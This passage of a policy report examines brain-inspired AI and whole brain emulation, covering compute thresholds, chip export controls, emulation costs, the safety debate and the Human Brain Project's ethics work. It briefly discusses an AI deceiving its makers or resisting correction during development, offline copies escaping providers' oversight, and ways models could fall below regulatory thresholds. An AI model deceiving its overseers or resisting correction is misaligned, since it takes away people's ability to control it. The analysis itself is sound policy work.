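The conversion accounts for less than 1 percent of the total, so the total depends heavily on whether regulators count the original model's training. Suppose a company converted a model with 400 billion parameters that someone else had trained on 10 trillion tokens. The original training took 2.4 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold. Converting it with 150 billion tokens would add only 3.6 × 10^23. If regulators counted only the second company's work, a very capable model with possibly damaged safety training would appear to be far below the threshold.

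Event-driven hardware would make the operation count less meaningful. An ordinary chip performs one multiplication and one addition for each connection. With SpikingBrain's average of 1.13 spikes, a neuromorphic chip would instead perform an average of 1.13 additions, which is 44 percent fewer operations for the same work. The additions also use whole numbers, so on a literal reading of the law the chip would perform no floating-point operations in this part of the calculation.

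None of this affects SpikingBrain's count, because its developers trained it on GPUs. If companies start training large models on event-driven chips, regulators could count the operations an ordinary chip would need for the same network. They would also have to decide how to treat networks that take many time steps to process each input.

With continual learning, training would also have no clear end. A model that took 10^24 operations to train and then used 10^22 a day to keep learning would cross the EU threshold after 900 days, long after its release.

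### Chip export controls

American controls on AI chips depend largely on how many operations a chip can perform per second, adjusted for the precision of the numbers. This measure is reasonable for GPUs but could underrate a chip that skips unnecessary work. If 90 percent of a network's inputs sent no spikes and the rest sent one each, a chip that performed 100 trillion additions a second could match an ordinary chip that performed 1,000 trillion multiplications and 1,000 trillion additions a second. SpikingBrain would not gain this advantage because its inputs average more than one spike.

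A chip's speed advantage depends on the task. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reports that researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences made a chip with 40-nanometre technology, several generations behind the most advanced chips. It reconstructed the surface of a brain 50 to 478 times faster than systems based on Nvidia's A100. That could be valuable in surgery, but it does not show that the chip could train a language model. A fairer test for export controls would measure how quickly a chip completes several standard AI tasks.

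So far, Chinese developers have made more progress getting around export controls with ordinary chips than with neuromorphic ones. Pan and colleagues report that MetaX's GPUs ran SpikingBrain 1.0 at 77 to 93 percent of the speed of an A100, and that training ran uninterrupted for more than two weeks. The model's spikes contributed to neither result. For version 2.0, the team went back to Nvidia chips.

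Efficient models could weaken oversight by moving AI out of data centres. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can watch for misuse, correct faults and switch the service off, but it can't do any of this with a copy that runs offline on someone else's computer. Pan and colleagues have already run a 1-billion-parameter version of SpikingBrain on a desktop processor, where it wrote long texts up to 15 times faster than a comparable ordinary model.

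## Whether whole brain emulation would be safer or more dangerous

SpikingBrain imitates one feature of the brain and has none of its drives, but a successful whole brain emulation would keep the drives, memories and habits of the brain it copied. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from the University of Oxford, describes how scientists might scan a brain and turn the scan into working software.

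Some people who work on AI safety think an emulated person would be the safest possible general AI. Others think that trying to make one would lead to dangerous AI sooner. Researchers are still far from being able to test either belief.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), an emulation needs recordings of brain activity, a map of the brain's wiring, and a computer model that combines the two.

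Mapping has advanced the most. Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers have finished this for roundworms and for adult fruit flies, whose brains have about 140,000 neurons. Tracing one fly neuron took about 11 hours of human work in 2018, while a later project needed about 19 minutes of corrections per neuron. The largest piece of human brain scanned this way is a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

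The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first roundworm, in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A short companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), shows it heading towards $1 by 2030. At those rates, complete maps would cost:

| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
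| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |

The actual cost would probably be higher, because mammals have bigger neurons. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly brain but is 10,000 times as large, so a microscope has to image about 20 times as much tissue per neuron. The companion summary gives budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human as thresholds, not forecasts. To stay within them, mappers would have to cut the cost to about $14 per mouse neuron and $1.16 per human neuron.

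Even a perfect wiring map would leave out a lot. For example, a spiking neuron might fire when its potential reaches 1, and another neuron might connect to it at ten points. If each connection adds 0.05, the total is 0.5 and the neuron doesn't fire, but if each adds 0.15, the total is 1.5 and it does. The map could look the same in both cases, because electron microscopes reveal little about the proteins that help set these strengths.

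Recordings of living brains could fill the gap, but nobody has yet recorded all of an animal's neurons at once. Researchers have recorded about 80 percent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a roundworm's neurons, usually too slowly to detect individual spikes. In mice the record is about a million neurons, or roughly 1 percent. Most recordings of a living brain also last only minutes or hours, whereas a preserved brain can be stored for years before it is imaged.

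Zanichelli and colleagues regard the lack of data as a more basic obstacle than computing power. They want researchers to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure in small animals, then apply this to mammals. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. The companion summary estimates that emulating an animal with under a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and suggests it could happen within the decade.

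### Large simulations that are not emulations

Some computer models already have as many neurons as a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues would call them simulations, because an emulation has to produce a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write just as she does, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

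In 2012, as part of DARPA's SyNAPSE program, IBM simulated about 530 billion neurons on an American government supercomputer, six times as many as a person has. But the neurons were simple, and their long-distance connections were only roughly based on those in a macaque's brain.

Fudan University in Shanghai has simulated 86 billion neurons, using a person's MRI scans to set the connections between regions. The model reproduces the slow changes in blood oxygen that a scanner detects. But MRI can't show individual synapses, so the model can't include whatever memories they store. The simulation ran about 120 times slower than a real brain, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by LessWrong user djbinder.

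A much smaller Chinese model comes closer to emulation. BAAIWorm, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, connects a simulated roundworm nervous system to a simulated body that can move around. But djbinder notes that it cannot learn, because its connections never change, and that it does not copy any individual worm.

The Virtual Epileptic Patient, a European model that grew out of the Human Brain Project, represents an individual patient's brain as regions linked according to that patient's scans. It helps doctors work out where seizures start, but it does not simulate individual neurons. A national program can therefore announce a model of a human brain without having made anything that remembers, wants or plans.

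### The virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the announcement. The makers' own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The software repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

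1. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg sets off taste neurons, and virtual dust sets off touch neurons in the antennae.
2. A model of the brain works out which neurons fire next. It has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million connections from a real fly's connectome.
3. The software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, such as two types involved in turning.
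4. Separate control programs turn the commands into movements of the body's 87 joints, which change what the fly senses next.

The connectome controls less of the simulated fly's behavior than the video suggests. The walking program was trained separately to imitate real flies, and Eon Systems' engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 such neurons. The visual system runs but has little influence on what the simulated fly does, and Eon calls it "decorative".

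The virtual fly also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. A real fly reacts differently to sugar after a meal and can learn to avoid a smell. The virtual fly shows that a wiring map can produce some simple reactions, but it does not test whether an emulation would keep an animal's memories or motives.

Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team connected a model of a roundworm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained the model to move it. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes this as a warning about deep learning in biology. Roundworms have no legs, so the result shows that training can produce lifelike movement even with the wrong animal's connectome.

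A map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, published in September 2026, could make future models more realistic. It covers about 166,700 neurons and includes the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. According to the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, within two days a graduate student had used the map, with help from GPT-6 Astra, to make a fly move around in the game Minecraft.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined several of these demonstrations and found that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly in the title had practised on one track of a music game, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. AI has made such demonstrations quick to build, but it can't supply missing measurements.

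### Why an emulated person might be safer

An emulation of a whole person would include the social drives that Byrnes expects engineers to leave out, and nobody would have to write a reward function or even understand how kindness works.

People could also judge an emulated person much as they judge one another. Her friends could talk to her, psychologists could test her, and her past conduct would be some guide to what she would do next. If she was trustworthy and could think quickly, she might help to make other AI safe. Even the researcher TsviBT, who wrote the LessWrong post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, would regard a complete emulation as mostly aligned and considers the risks of having one well worth taking.

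Another attraction is that progress would be easier to measure than in most alignment research. One commenter on the post points out that ordinary scientists could check a mouse emulation with a series of tests. For example, they could teach a mouse to run a maze, scan its brain and see whether the emulation could still run it.

An emulation of a human would not necessarily be safe, however. Many people have abused power, and an emulation might have far more power than any ruler has had. The emulated person would also wake up without a body, in a situation no human has experienced.

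Small errors in the copy could matter too. Drugs, hormones and lack of sleep all affect how people feel and remember, and djbinder expects that slightly wrong rules for changing synapses would have effects like those of long-term drug use. The person might be recognisable but have a different personality. Such errors could also build up. If a fault made some habit 1 percent stronger every day, a week of tests could easily miss the 7 percent difference, but after a year the habit would be 38 times as strong.

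Engineers may be tempted to fill gaps in the data with machine learning. TsviBT warns that this would weaken the case that emulation is safe, because the added parts would not come from a human brain. The result might act like the original person for 30 seconds and then gradually become less human as its artificial learning rules took effect.

### How partial emulations could help AI developers

TsviBT's main objection is that this research would strengthen other AI long before it produced an emulated person:

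1. Some parts of the brain's workings are much easier to measure than others, so researchers will learn to copy them one at a time.
2. Some of those parts will be useful on their own. An accurate model of how the cortex learns might be one.
3. AI developers will take the useful parts, make them larger and train them for their own purposes.
4. The resulting AI will have some of the brain's abilities without the rest of the person, and it will arrive before the emulation that was supposed to make AI safe.

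If this is right, emulation research does harm until it has almost completely succeeded, and whether a given project is worth pursuing depends on its odds. Nobody knows the real numbers, but as an illustration, suppose a complete emulation counts as a gain of 100 and a useful fragment in the hands of AI developers counts as a loss of 10. A project with a 5 percent chance of the gain and a 60 percent chance of the loss then has an expected value of 5 − 6 = −1. If the chance of the gain is 10 percent instead, the expected value is 10 − 6 = +4.

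djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on whole brain emulation would bring general AI forward by only about a day, because most past advances in deep learning have owed little to neuroscience. That figure is an average over many possible projects, including an occasional breakthrough, whereas TsviBT warns about the rare project that succeeds in copying something important.

In the discussion below the post, Byrnes agrees that an organisation trying to emulate a whole person would probably do harm, but he defends brain mapping. A connectome shows a brain at one moment, not how it learns. Laboratories have already studied the mouse cortex in great detail, so he doubts that a complete map would reveal much more about its learning rules. He thinks a map would be more useful for the steering part of the brain, which has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. By his estimate, researchers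 carefully describe only about ten a year. At that rate the work would take centuries, and a complete map could show which groups to study first.

TsviBT is less certain that mapping alone is harmful, but notes that any project to emulate a person would have to map the cortex as well. Once the project published its map, anyone could use it. TsviBT and Byrnes also disagree about strategy. TsviBT mainly wants to delay general AI, while Byrnes expects any delay to end eventually and wants alignment research to be ready when it does.

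The evidence on brain maps so far favors Byrnes's view. Even MICrONS has helped neuroscience more than AI, although AI developers might still find a use for it. This is a reason for public programs to map the steering regions before they fund any work aimed at emulating a person.

### Copying, speeding up and altering people

A complete emulation would bring different dangers. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that copyable brains would have an enormous economic impact. A company could scan one excellent engineer's brain and start a thousand fully trained copies.

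In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole. For example, an employer could save an emulation of a well-rested worker, run a copy for a day, delete that copy in the evening and start again from the saved version. Most people would object to being deleted, but copies that cared more about their group than about their own survival would cooperate, so employers would make more of them.

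The members of a superorganism would trust one another because they had so much in common. It could therefore be good at solving coordination problems between countries, but it could also override everyone else's values. Shulman's argument weakens the claim that emulations are safe because they start with human values. Employers would choose whom to copy, and after many rounds of selection the typical emulation might be very unlike the typical person. Deliberate changes to an emulation's brain could have the same effect much faster.

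In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2013) argued that the risk depends on whether scanning or fast computers arrive first. If scanning is ready while computers are still slow, the first emulations will be few and slow, and society will have time to adjust. If computers are already fast, somebody could run huge numbers of emulations as soon as the first scan succeeds. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner. AI companies have since built vast data centres, so part of that advantage may already be gone.

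Eckersley and Sandberg's other main concern was computer security. A thief who copied an emulation would have a skilled worker he could alter or threaten, and he could use stolen computing power to run more copies. They favour developing emulation openly if engineers can keep computers secure, so that no one group gets far ahead. Without that security, openness may make things worse.

### Whether emulation would arrive in time

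djbinder thinks emulated people will come too late and cost too much to affect the arrival of general AI. The memo quotes Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the brain emulation report, who hazards a guess of about $1 billion for a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. Schons adds that the costs could be ten times higher, and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. djbinder expects general AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10.

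General AI could then speed up the remaining work, but tissue would still take time to grow and prepare.

| Step after general AI arrives | djbinder's estimate |
|---|---|
| Grow neurons and learn the rules by which they change | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan a mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

The steps mostly have to happen in order, so they add up to between 7 and 20 months. Any serious mistake would add more.

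The cost of running an emulation comes mainly from computer memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. At 20 bytes each, they would need 3.4 million gigabytes, the memory of about 42,500 Nvidia H100 chips. Leaving out the weakest connections might halve this, and djbinder's central estimate is 20,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. It might run at up to five times human speed, which would reduce the price of an hour's thought to as little as $8,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a skilled professional's time.

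At these prices, a thousand copies would cost $40 million an hour, so Shulman's scenario would not begin soon after the first emulation. Computing is getting cheaper, and if its cost halved every two years, an emulation would cost the same as the professional after roughly 11 to 15 years. But other AI would also become cheaper over that period, and djbinder expects it to remain far better value.

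The dates are also based on funding staying modest, and djbinder accepts that spending on the scale of the AI industry could bring them forward. Some researchers have considered a crash program. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records a discussion with Sandberg and others about one such plan.

An international ban on more advanced AI would give emulation time to catch up. djbinder considers this the best case for funding emulation, but estimates only about a 1 percent chance of such a ban in a world where emulations would also be useful for safety. A commenter on TsviBT's post argues that governments should subsidise emulation if they ever agree on a ban. TsviBT replies that emulation research could be another way to produce the banned AI.

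Another suggestion in that discussion is to use emulations that stay accurate only for a limited time. Such an emulation might check an AI's work and then be restarted. TsviBT doubts that 30 seconds would be long enough to tell good work from bad, but thinks a month probably would be. An emulation that lasted a month would have to form new memories, which is the part of the problem researchers understand least.

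The estimates make it unlikely that emulated people will be ready to supervise the first general AI. They are a much weaker argument against brain mapping, because Byrnes's plan requires understanding only the circuits behind human drives. djbinder agrees that neuroscientists could learn about those circuits long before anyone completes an emulation.

### Whether an emulation could suffer

If pain depends on what a brain's neurons do, an emulation that accurately copies their activity might feel pain too. Philosophers disagree about this, and asking the emulation would not settle it, because a good copy of a person would say it was in pain whenever the person would, whether or not it felt anything.

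Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of Brain Emulations*, recommends that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental life as the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would then deserve the same care as a laboratory mouse, including virtual painkillers.

Some people felt sorry for the virtual flies of 2026. Mineault replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He is probably right, because the models leave out so much, but this will be less reassuring as the models become more complete.

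The problem would be much worse with people. Early emulations might wake up confused or in pain, and researchers would probably have to test many faulty versions. The usual ways of controlling software would also be ethically doubtful. Resetting an emulated person would erase her memories, and deleting the only copy might amount to killing her. Anyone who trusts an emulation because it is a person would struggle to justify treating it this way.

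## How the Human Brain Project handled ethics and military use

Alongside its brain modeling, the Human Brain Project paid philosophers to study ideas such as simulation and consciousness, and social scientists to consider how people might use or misuse the results. Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from the people who did it. *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (Bitsch, 2023) collects their essays for the project's final summit, and several openly describe what failed.

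EBRAINS reports that the Human Brain Project consistently spent 3 to 5 percent of its money on ethical and social questions. If that share applies to the €607 million from the EU, the total was between €18 million and €30 million over ten years. About a quarter of this spending went to philosophy and neuroethics, the study of ethical and conceptual questions that brain research raises.

The program followed an approach called responsible research and innovation, which asks scientists to consider the social effects of their work while they can still change it. It responds to a problem known as the dilemma of control. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't tell what it will do to society. By the time they know, too many people depend on it. The project's answer was to keep doing four things throughout its life:

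- anticipation, or imagining possible effects, which was the job of the Foresight Lab at King's College London
- reflection on the ideas and values behind the research, led by philosophers at Uppsala University
- engagement with the public and outside experts, led by the Danish Board of Technology
- action on the results, which fell mainly to an ethics support team at De Montfort University in Leicester

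Ordinary ethics review would have missed much of this. A university committee usually decides on a study before it starts, and its main task is to protect the people or animals involved. *Beyond Research Ethics* (Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, 2019), written by members of the support team, argues that this focus can hide larger issues and that committee members may not know enough to foresee a study's effects. A team writing software for a robot, for example, might have no research participants. The ethics staff therefore preferred to keep talking with scientists rather than have them fill in a form once.

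### Who could raise a concern

The project's system for raising concerns grew over several years. By the end of 2018 it worked as follows, according to Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles (2023), in *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue*:

1. Each division of the project appointed at least one Ethics Rapporteur from among its own scientists, engineers or managers. Some rapporteurs surveyed their colleagues, some asked at meetings, and others did most of the thinking alone.
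2. Once a year, the rapporteur summarised the division's ethical issues on a single page.
3. The rapporteur and the division's leaders discussed the page with the ethics staff and the independent Ethics Advisory Board.
4. Rapporteurs could take possible misuse to the Dual Use Working Group, which met online every two months. About 15 people usually attended, for about an hour.
5. The ethics staff could recommend changes to the project's governing bodies, which decided whether to adopt them.

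The project also had a register of concerns and an ombudsperson.

Suppose an engineer wrote software that helped a rescue robot find people in smoke, then realised that it could also help a weapon find targets. The rapporteur would describe the problem on the annual page and raise it in the working group. The group might suggest that the team publish its method but keep the trained software private. If the team refused, the ethics staff could take the matter to the directors. A local ethics committee could block an experiment on people or animals, but the working group's role was to advise and persuade.

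The independent board began as two committees, which the project appointed in 2014 with 15 members between them. One covered research ethics and the other covered wider legal and social questions. The research ethics committee duplicated the work of local committees, so the project merged the two in 2015 into a single board of nine.

Three former members, Berit Bringedal, Markus Christen and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, describe its problems in Bitsch's collection. The mandate was so vague that the members spent their first months working out what to do. They were unpaid volunteers, and they never had complete information about the personal data the teams were collecting. They eventually dealt only with the larger issues that coordinators and team leaders submitted.

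That last limit weakened the board's independence, because the people with the most to lose from awkward questions helped decide which questions reached it. The rapporteurs also gave the board information, but they belonged to the divisions they reported on. The former members also say they found no effective way to deal with exaggerated promises or with the risk that the project had become "too big to fail". They recommend that future projects write a detailed mandate before appointing a board, and consider paying its members.

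### The civilian rule and its limits

The EU rule that limited the project to civil applications treated dual use in the traditional way, as research with both civilian and military uses.

Members of the Foresight Lab thought this distinction too crude, and set out their case in *The Limits of Dual Use*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. University scientists and scientists with military funding often contribute to the same line of research, so their work can be hard to separate. Armed forces also use technology for harmless purposes, such as treating injured soldiers, while a civilian police force can use it to repress people. The lab members therefore wanted regulators to concentrate on specific harmful political, security, intelligence and military uses.

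The wider definition covers harmful uses that the civilian rule misses because they aren't military. For example, a political party might use a model of emotional responses to manipulate voters, or the police might use brain-inspired image recognition to follow protesters. But almost any research could lead to some harmful use in one of the four areas, so scientists can't use the definition to decide which dangers deserve attention.

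The civilian rule also applied only to the project's own work. It could stop a team from using its EU grant to design a weapon, but an army could still read the team's papers, and a scientist at the same university might have separate military funding for related research. Research Professional News quotes the ethics staff as noting "considerable interpenetration" between civilian and security research at many universities.

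### The 2018 opinion on responsible dual use

The ethics staff began work in 2015 on a formal opinion that combined their research with recommendations to the project and to governments. They first consulted specialists at a two-day seminar in March 2016, where scientists discussed military and surveillance uses of robotics and computational neuroscience with experts on arms control and bioethics, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Dual use, future computing, neurorobotics and the Human Brain Project*.

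They then consulted the public in two stages. People in 12 countries answered an online survey, and the organisers used the results to plan full-day meetings in four of those countries. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *We ask European citizens*, participants at the meetings would discuss whether some research should be off limits because of the risk of misuse. In all, 2,289 citizens took part, according to the Board's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use of HBP*. The team also needed the specialists, because a public consultation can show which uses people find unacceptable but is a poor guide to which uses are technically likely.

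It also needed the project's own scientists, who were often short of time. In 2017 and 2018, Ulnicane and colleagues helped run workshops with laboratories whose research seemed more likely to raise problems. They limited each workshop to about 20 people, mainly doctoral students and early-career researchers, and promised to keep the discussion confidential. The scientists suggested using scenarios that resembled science fiction, which let them discuss a misuse close to their own research without accusing themselves or a colleague.

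The team published the opinion on 21 December 2018. It defines "dual use of concern" as brain research and brain-inspired computing for use in any of the four areas, if the work could threaten people's peace, health, safety or well-being. The definition also covers work for these areas by people who don't responsibly consider that possibility. Examples include drugs or devices to enhance soldiers, the manipulation of emotions, and weapons that use AI to find and attack targets.

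The opinion's recommendations included continuous checks on brain research for harmful uses, training for scientists, and stronger oversight of military and intelligence uses. The project's directors set up the Dual Use Working Group that same month, but the advice had taken three years to prepare and the project was already half over.

### The difficulty of open science

The opinion described open science as an obstacle to managing how others apply brain research. The EU wanted scientists to share their results widely, and the project was building EBRAINS for that purpose. Researchers at the workshops worried about who would use such an open service and for what.

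The project could control the use of some things it shared more than others. An operator can check who applies to use a supercomputer or sensitive data, ask what they plan to do and withdraw their access later. But nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it has appeared in a journal and people have copied it. The working group cooperated with the project's data governance group on rules for access to data, where such rules could have the most effect.

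Secrecy would also have had drawbacks. If the engineer in the earlier example kept the rescue software private, hospitals and fire services could not check it for faults, and an army with good engineers might develop something similar anyway. The best time to raise a concern was therefore before publication, and a page written once a year could easily come too late.

The working group also had trouble getting scientists to identify concerns. Ulnicane and colleagues report that some said misuse was a remote possibility, while others said that anything could be misused. Both answers make further thought seem pointless. Surveys of whole divisions could predictably turn up no dual use issues, because people took the term to mean military research. Some scientists may also have feared that an honest answer would harm their field.

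The workshops avoided some of these problems but took a lot of preparation, and the project had more than 100 laboratories. The ethics staff reached the laboratories without workshops mainly through lectures, online training and sessions at student conferences. Some of the students they met had never considered that anyone might misuse their research.

### How the project treated advanced AI

Most of these efforts concerned what people might do with the project's technology. The possibility that an AI might escape its makers' control received less attention. The ethics staff did address it in *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project* (Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues, 2018), which discusses general AI's potential to threaten humanity's survival, along with nearer dangers from specialised AI. They take the risk seriously and say that the project "could make a significant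 contribution" to the development of AI. The journal *Futures* published the paper in a special issue linked to a 2016 Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk.

Aicardi and colleagues wanted to give policymakers practical evidence of how a research project can handle such questions, using machine intelligence as an example. Their paper is therefore more about how an organisation should discuss the danger than about how engineers might keep a brain-inspired AI under control.

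The project's formal advice on AI concentrated on nearer-term problems. In 2019 the ethics staff began work on the Human Brain Project's *Opinion on Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in 2021. Achim Rosemann of De Montfort University summarises it in Bitsch's collection. The challenges he lists include opaque systems, premature or harmful applications, commercial pressure, threats to democratic freedoms, and the transfer of technology to other countries. He mentions collective safety but does not list loss of control. Three of the six recommendations set out a research program on commercial use and international transfer.

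The project considered loss of control in its foresight work, but its formal opinion treated the dangers of AI as matters of trust, transparency and misuse. It does not seem to have published a reason for the shift, though the way it chose topics probably explains much of it. The ethics staff could work on only four or five subjects at a time. After discussions with scientists and the ethics board, they gave priority to those that seemed most immediately relevant to the project's research, which made general AI an unlikely choice.

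European politics had the same effect. The AI opinion was meant to draw lessons from the existing debate about AI, which in Europe was largely about trustworthiness. For example, the recommendations in *AI 360*, the Danish Board of Technology's report on a 2019 expert meeting, include labels for AI products, an AI ombudsperson and online anonymity by default.

The participants disagree about how early AI became an ethical issue for the project. Ulnicane and colleagues say that an early map of the project's ethical issues included AI. But Bernd Stahl, the project's ethics director, wrote in 2023 that the ethics of AI had not been "on the radar" at the beginning. Perhaps AI was on the map but received little attention.

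Stahl concludes from the project's ten years that ethical issues generally change slowly, so past issues are a good guide to future ones, though he allows that new capabilities may raise new concerns. His rule works well for data protection and consent, which every large medical project has to deal with, but it would work badly for an AI that learned to deceive its makers, because no earlier research project had faced one.

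Concentrating on nearer problems was reasonable for the robots and neuromorphic computers that the project built, which were nowhere near general AI. Misuse by governments or companies was a more plausible danger. But the concept of dual use is poorly suited to finding problems of control, because it directs attention to people with harmful purposes. The warehouse robot whose brakes stop responding to people after it has learned from its surroundings is dangerous even if everyone involved means well. To catch that kind of fault, the annual page would have needed other questions, such as what the system learns to seek, whether it keeps learning after its tests, and who can switch it off.

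### What changed as a result

The clearest change in the project's science was the addition of The Virtual Brain, a program for simulating whole brains, which was unrelated to risk. In June 2015 the Foresight Lab held a workshop in Switzerland for people who build brain models, including some from outside the project. The workshop started a conversation with the program's makers, who later joined the project, and their software became a key part of it. The lab's members call this the main long-term effect of their work with brain modellers and say they had not expected it.

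The dual-use work had less visible results. Ulnicane and colleagues say the workshops changed how the teams involved reported the possible consequences of their research. No published account seems to name an experiment the project cancelled or a result it withheld because of possible misuse. Much of the research was at an early stage, so there may have been little to cancel. Some changes may also have gone unrecorded because the discussions were confidential.

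The ethics program also worked to increase the share of women in the project's scientific leadership positions, which rose from 16 percent in September 2017 to 36 percent in January 2022. The team responsible had agreed with one of the governing boards on a numerical measure of progress, asked leaders for written commitments, and checked the figures. The increase may have had other causes too, but the project could tell whether women's representation was improving, whereas it had no comparable measure for dual use.

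The Foresight Lab's members concluded that they had raised awareness among some researchers but their work needed more influence over the direction of research. They wanted future foresight teams to join at the planning stage and have an accepted role with the governing bodies. The lab closed in 2020, when the project reorganised and spread much of its ethics work among the scientific divisions.

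René von Schomberg, a philosopher who helped develop the idea of responsible innovation, accepts that the project did its research more responsibly but doubts that this extended to the resulting products. He says its technology transfer office seemed to support anything with commercial potential. Companies could turn open brain data into devices whose inner workings they kept secret, and regulators and scientists would be unable to check what those devices did. He proposes a code of conduct for companies that use the project's data, possibly as a condition of their licences.

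The European Commission's experts focused more on the project's products than on its ethics program. Their report, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), counts 12 new companies and 35 results ready for further development. It has chapters on neuromorphic computing, brain-inspired AI and robotics, but none on the ethics program. The main assessments of that program therefore come from its own staff and advisers. *Governance of dual-use research in the EU*, for example, shows that Ulnicane co-chaired the working group she describes. These insiders' criticisms are easier to trust than the successes they report, since they had little reason to exaggerate their own failures.

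### What survives in EBRAINS

The project's ethics staff tried to build their methods into EBRAINS before their funding ended in 2023. A task force wrote a statement of EBRAINS's ethical aims, which the board of directors adopted. The task force also helped draft plans for an Ethics and Society Committee to guide and advise EBRAINS. The plans did not describe a power to refuse a user or stop a project.

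The training material, which has outlasted the team that wrote it, includes 17 modules on subjects such as data governance and dual use. EBRAINS's *Dual Use of Concern and Misuse* tool explains the wider definition of dual use to scientists and helps them look for problems in their own work. George Ogoh, who describes the training program in Bitsch's collection, warned that future users would have trouble finding such resources and might not use them unless required to.

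EBRAINS also has less money to spend on people. If it spent 5 percent of its current EU grant on ethics, that would be about €630,000 a year, compared with the original project's average of about €3 million a year. A smaller organisation can make up for some of this by building the checks into its normal procedures. For example, it could ask everyone who applies for computer time a few questions about misuse, and send the difficult cases to an expert.

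### How the AI Act treats research

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, after the project ended. Article 2 exempts AI that developers build and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research, testing and development on other AI systems before they go on the market or into service, except tests in real-world conditions. Other laws still apply, including data protection laws.

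If a university team built a brain-inspired control system for a hospital robot, its position would change as the work moved out of the laboratory.

| Stage | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The team trains the system in a simulated hospital | No |
| The team shares its code with other scientists, with no commercial purpose | Usually not |
| A new company tries out the robot on a real ward before selling it | Probably, because the exemption for early research does not cover real-world tests |
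| The company sells the robot | Yes, with duties that depend on what the robot does |
| An army adapts the code for a purely military robot | No |

The last row matters for dual use because the Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The civilian rule would have prevented the university team from spending its EU grant on a weapon, but neither that rule nor the Act would apply to an army that used the published code with its own money. Other laws might apply, including export controls and the laws of war.

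A free service can still fall under the Act, because a company can place a system on the market without charging for it if it supplies the system as part of a commercial activity. If EBRAINS offered an AI tool to companies as well as scientists, its lawyers would have to consider the purpose and terms of the service as well as the price.

The research exemption makes sense for most AI, which can do little harm until people use it. But Byrnes argues that a capable system might deceive its makers or resist correction during development, and the exemption is less suited to that risk. A laboratory that trained such a system purely for research would have no duties under the Act, even if the system passed the computing threshold that applies to commercial models. Its funder could still impose conditions. Applicants for EU research grants already have to state on an ethics form whether they will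 develop or use AI, so the Commission could ask those building systems that learn and plan how they intend to control them.

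## How the US programs handle ethics and safety

The NIH BRAIN Initiative has had its own ethics advisers since 2015. Their duties are broad enough to include how an AI built from brain research might behave, but the advisers have focused on the people whose brains researchers scan, record and treat.

### Advisers, principles and grants

The advisers belong to the Neuroethics Working Group. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *What is Neuroethics?*, they look for ethical problems in current and planned research, publish guidance and sometimes advise funded scientists. The co-chairs are Nita Farahany of Duke University's law school and Amy McGuire of Baylor College of Medicine. NIH decides whether to act on the group's advice.

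In 2018 the group published eight guiding principles, which ask researchers to:

- put safety first
- watch for effects on people's capacity, autonomy and agency
- keep brain data private
- consider how others might use their tools to do harm
- take care when moving those tools into medicine or other uses
- respond to the public's concerns about the brain
- encourage public education and discussion
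- act justly and share the benefits

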